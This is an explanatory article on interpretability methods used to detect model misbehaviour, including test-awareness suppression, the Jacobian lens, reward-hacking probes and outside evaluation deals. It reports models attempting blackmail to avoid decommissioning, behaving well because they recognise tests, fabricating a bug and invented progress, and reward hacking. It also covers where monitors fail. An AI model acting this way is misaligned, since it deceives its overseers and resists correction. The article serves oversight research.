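Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often recognised when it was being tested. Before the release, researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The 0% score had therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test.

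*Verbalizable Representations* describes a later experiment of this kind on the same model, Sonnet 4.5. The model played an assistant with access to a company's email. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to decommission it that day. The researchers chose 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", and removed the directions for them from the model's activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without this change.

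| | Unmodified model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The model's reasoning gave testers grounds to suspect that it was behaving well because it was being tested, but didn't show what it would have done otherwise. The intervention provided evidence of this that was hard to get from behaviour alone. Testers could also have tried to write a more convincing scenario, but the model might still have treated it as a test.

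The 7% is not a forecast of how often the model would blackmail people in real use. Even with the directions removed, it did not attempt blackmail in 167 of the 180 runs, mostly because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong. Removing the directions may also have had effects besides hiding the test. For example, a model that can't represent "fake" might be worse at doubting an email. One way to check is to remove the same number of directions for unrelated words and see whether blackmail also rises.

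Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, also warns that stopping a language model from writing "this is a test" could change what it decides, whatever its activations represent, because its later words depend on its earlier ones. He still expects that some of the effect is real, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If the true rate in those runs had been 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail would have been only about 2%. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they come from six versions of one story, so the evidence is probably weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

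### Turning activations into sentences

A direction for "fake" is useful only to someone who already thinks of looking for it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, are meant to describe activations without being told what to look for. They work in two steps:

1. One language model takes an activation vector and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
2. Another model gets only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.

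Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, these descriptions don't need to be labelled, and because they are sentences, they can also express how concepts relate.

The description can still be wrong, because training checks only the rebuilt vector, not whether the description is true. Suppose a vector represents only that a passage is about a spider, and the description is "a frightened child asks about a spider". The second model can rebuild the vector from the word "spider" and ignore the rest, so training doesn't penalize the invented child. Language models are very good at adding plausible details like this.

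Someone could delete "frightened" and check whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, the word probably contributed nothing to the reconstruction. But the two models might be using "frightened" as a private code for the presence of a question. Deleting it would then make the reconstruction worse, even though nobody in the text was frightened.

*Verbalizable Representations* lists this risk of ungrounded text and the high cost as drawbacks of methods that write free descriptions. Nanda is not fully convinced that natural language autoencoders are a good way to detect test awareness. He is somewhat reassured that they agree with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published two months later, but he notes that both methods rely on how models represent words. They could therefore make some of the same mistakes.

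### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of single words. It improves on the logit lens, an older method that takes a vector from an intermediate layer of a transformer and applies the matrix that normally converts the final layer's vector into token scores. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may represent the same concept along a different direction than the final layer does.

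The Jacobian lens first estimates how a vector in layer ℓ affects the final layer. It uses derivatives, which measure how much a very small change in one quantity changes another:

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the running vector at position t in layer ℓ, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The readout is then:

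lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix that produces the scores, norm is the usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

For example, suppose the vectors in a toy network have two numbers. In the final layer, the first number raises the score of "spider" and the second raises the score of "web". In one text, adding 1 to the second number in a middle layer adds 1 to the first final number. In another text, the same change adds 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second. On average, it adds 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. A middle-layer vector of (0, 2) therefore becomes (1.6, 0.4), which ranks "spider" first. The logit lens would score (0, 2) without this conversion and rank "web" first.

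Averaging matters because a concept can affect the output in many ways that are specific to one text. Averaging leaves roughly the model's general tendency to say the word at some point if the vector contains the concept. The researchers can also reverse the calculation to get a direction in layer ℓ for each token, then add that direction, remove it or swap it for another.

### Evidence for a workspace

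The researchers compare these directions to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. In that theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. The researchers ask whether some of a model's representations work similarly, in that the model can report them and use them in many tasks. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

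In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The model copied the sentence correctly, and "orange" was the lens's top word across a range of layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

Other experiments tested whether the model uses these representations. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

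Exchanging the animals worked in earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly, which fits a network that first finds the animal and then its number of legs. If the spider direction already contained a little of the answer "8", both exchanges should work in the same layers. Nanda considered a related alternative for questions about countries, in which the model adds a general "Frenchness" to "capital city" and gets Paris without ever identifying France. He thinks the same difference in layers makes this unlikely.

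The researchers also found each intermediate concept by a separate method, averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split the result into a part that a few lens directions could express and the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the remainder was kept from affecting the lens part.

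### What bypasses the workspace

Some of a model's computation doesn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

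Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position, over a wide range of layers, had similarly uneven effects. The model could barely answer two-step questions, but it classified the sentiment of a text as well as before. Its performance on maths word problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps, presumably because it didn't have to keep intermediate results in its activations.

This limits the lens as a safety tool. The researchers don't claim that all deceptive or strategic reasoning passes through the workspace, and a behaviour a model has practised enough might bypass it, as writing Spanish does. Finding no suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bad intentions.

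The exchange experiments convinced Nanda that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but he thinks the lens only roughly approximates it. The lens can show only concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also shows the variables in a computation but not how the network computes them. With two junior researchers, he reproduced many of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to calculate the average. They also found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. Steering against those tokens made the model worse at resolving the ambiguity, though Nanda calls this result preliminary.

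### What the lens adds to an audit

Anthropic's researchers applied the lens to the model from the 2025 exercise at the start of its answers to ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the request had nothing to do with either. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not find them in the model with the objective.

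An auditor who saw those two words would have had a very good clue. Nanda was impressed, since the original task had taken many researchers a while. But he suspects that training a model on a narrow objective makes it represent that subject all the time. A real model that picked up a bad objective as a small part of varied training might show much weaker signs of it.

Another case comes from the system card for Opus 4.5, which describes how Anthropic tested the model. The model searched the web for interpretability research, and the auditor gave it made-up results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its answer and reported invented progress instead. The answer alone could suggest that it was covering up bad news. But the lens's top words on the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the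 model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda says he would not have thought of that explanation himself.

In the examples from Opus 4.6, someone reading the whole transcript could have caught the misbehaviour without the lens. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. The lens helps more with judging whether the model made a mistake or fabricated the bug deliberately.

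Researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how often the lens would mislead an auditor. Nanda recommends using the lens to suggest explanations, then testing them by other means. One online commenter tried a version of it on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that sometimes secretly followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, while a simple method based on which words appeared in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance for calling the lens better. However, the lens did not find concealment where there was none.

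### Training based on the workspace account

The workspace account also led to a new training method. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also affect how it behaves without interruption.

The researchers took tasks that Haiku 4.5 had partly finished and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained the model to answer with a reflection on honesty and other principles, but did not train it on the tasks. They then tested it without asking any such question.

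One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model had to write a progress report, and another model scored each report from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. When the researchers removed 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection from the trained model, the average rose back to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model made no difference. In a second test, in which the model's instructions told it to deceive users, the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 after the training, and removing directions reversed only part of the drop.

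Nanda thought this work was very cool but weak evidence for the workspace account, because researchers could have arrived at the same training from other theories of how language models work. The fall from 0.25 to 0.07 is useful to a developer whether or not the workspace account is right. Behavioural tests were enough to measure the fall, but looking at the model's internals helped in choosing what to try and checking why it worked.

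### Catching models that cheat

Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs by three of the most capable open models, depending on the model and the benchmark. The rates are high partly because Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory.

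The researchers looked for a signal by subtracting average activations on simple made-up code examples, the same basic method others have used for honesty. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. They found one about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and another about a network that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither was an example of cheating code, so the direction is less likely to track only a quirk of the made-up examples.

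Probes for this signal caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. The probes also worked well on data outside Goodfire's training set and needed little enough compute to run in real time. Supporters of smaller goals ask for this kind of comparison, but Goodfire sells interpretability tools and has an interest in the result.

Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause runs and to find tasks that are impossible without cheating, so developers can fix those tasks. Neither use carries the risk of training a model against the probe.

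### Signals and mechanisms

These results required different amounts of knowledge about how the model works, but none required a traced circuit, let alone a complete account of the network.

| Result | What the researchers relied on | What they could leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting reward hacking | A direction that accompanies cheating | What the model does with the signal, and why it cheats |
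| Suppressing test awareness | Directions that affect behaviour when someone removes them | How the model recognises a test, and how this leads to better behaviour |
| Changing "8" to "6" | A representation of the animal that comes between the question and the answer | How later layers get from an animal to its number of legs |
| Training on reflections | A hypothesis that silent reasoning uses representations of possible speech | Which components do the reasoning |

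The reward-hacking probe is useful purely as a signal, and it would work just as well if the direction it reads were a by-product that no later component used. The leg-counting result comes closest to explaining a mechanism, because it identifies an intermediate step and shows that the answer depends on it. It also has the least immediate practical use.

Understanding the mechanism behind a signal would be most useful for predicting when the signal will fail, as Gao argued about safety methods in general. Without that understanding, developers have to retest a probe on every new model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

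### The 2027 target

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-run aim to a brain scan that would probably identify a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would try to fix the faults, then scan the model again to check whether the fixes had worked. His own prediction was more cautious than the company's goal. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this kind of reliable diagnosis within five to ten years.

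As of December 2026, researchers can sometimes detect a problem from a model's internals, and the methods have improved a lot since Amodei wrote. The cases above do not show that researchers can reliably detect most problems. In the hidden-objective exercise, people had planted the problem. In the tests with planted bugs and made-up search results, someone had already noticed something odd in the transcript. The reward-hacking probes come closest to detection at scale, but they cover only one kind of problem.

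False alarms could also make a good detector unreliable in practice. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains deliberate deception, and a monitor flags 99% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. In a million transcripts, it would flag 99 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. The monitor might still help people choose which transcripts to read, but an alarm alone would not show that a transcript was deceptive.

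Anthropic could test the target properly by repeating the 2025 exercise with many more models, planting different kinds of problems in some and none in others, without telling the auditors which were which. This would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Comparing these auditors with a group that had no access to the models' internals would show how much the tools added. Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a high score would be only partial evidence.

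### OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire

Other developers have also started to want these tools. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down the purchase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

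On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations working with the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

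Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's and METR's work is closer to an audit. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers.

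Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is good evidence that a leading developer expects to benefit from partial knowledge of its models' internals. It doesn't yet show that this knowledge helps find problems other methods miss. Goodfire could provide evidence of that by publishing how many problems its tools found during training, how many of those OpenAI's other monitors had already caught, and how often the tools raised false alarms.
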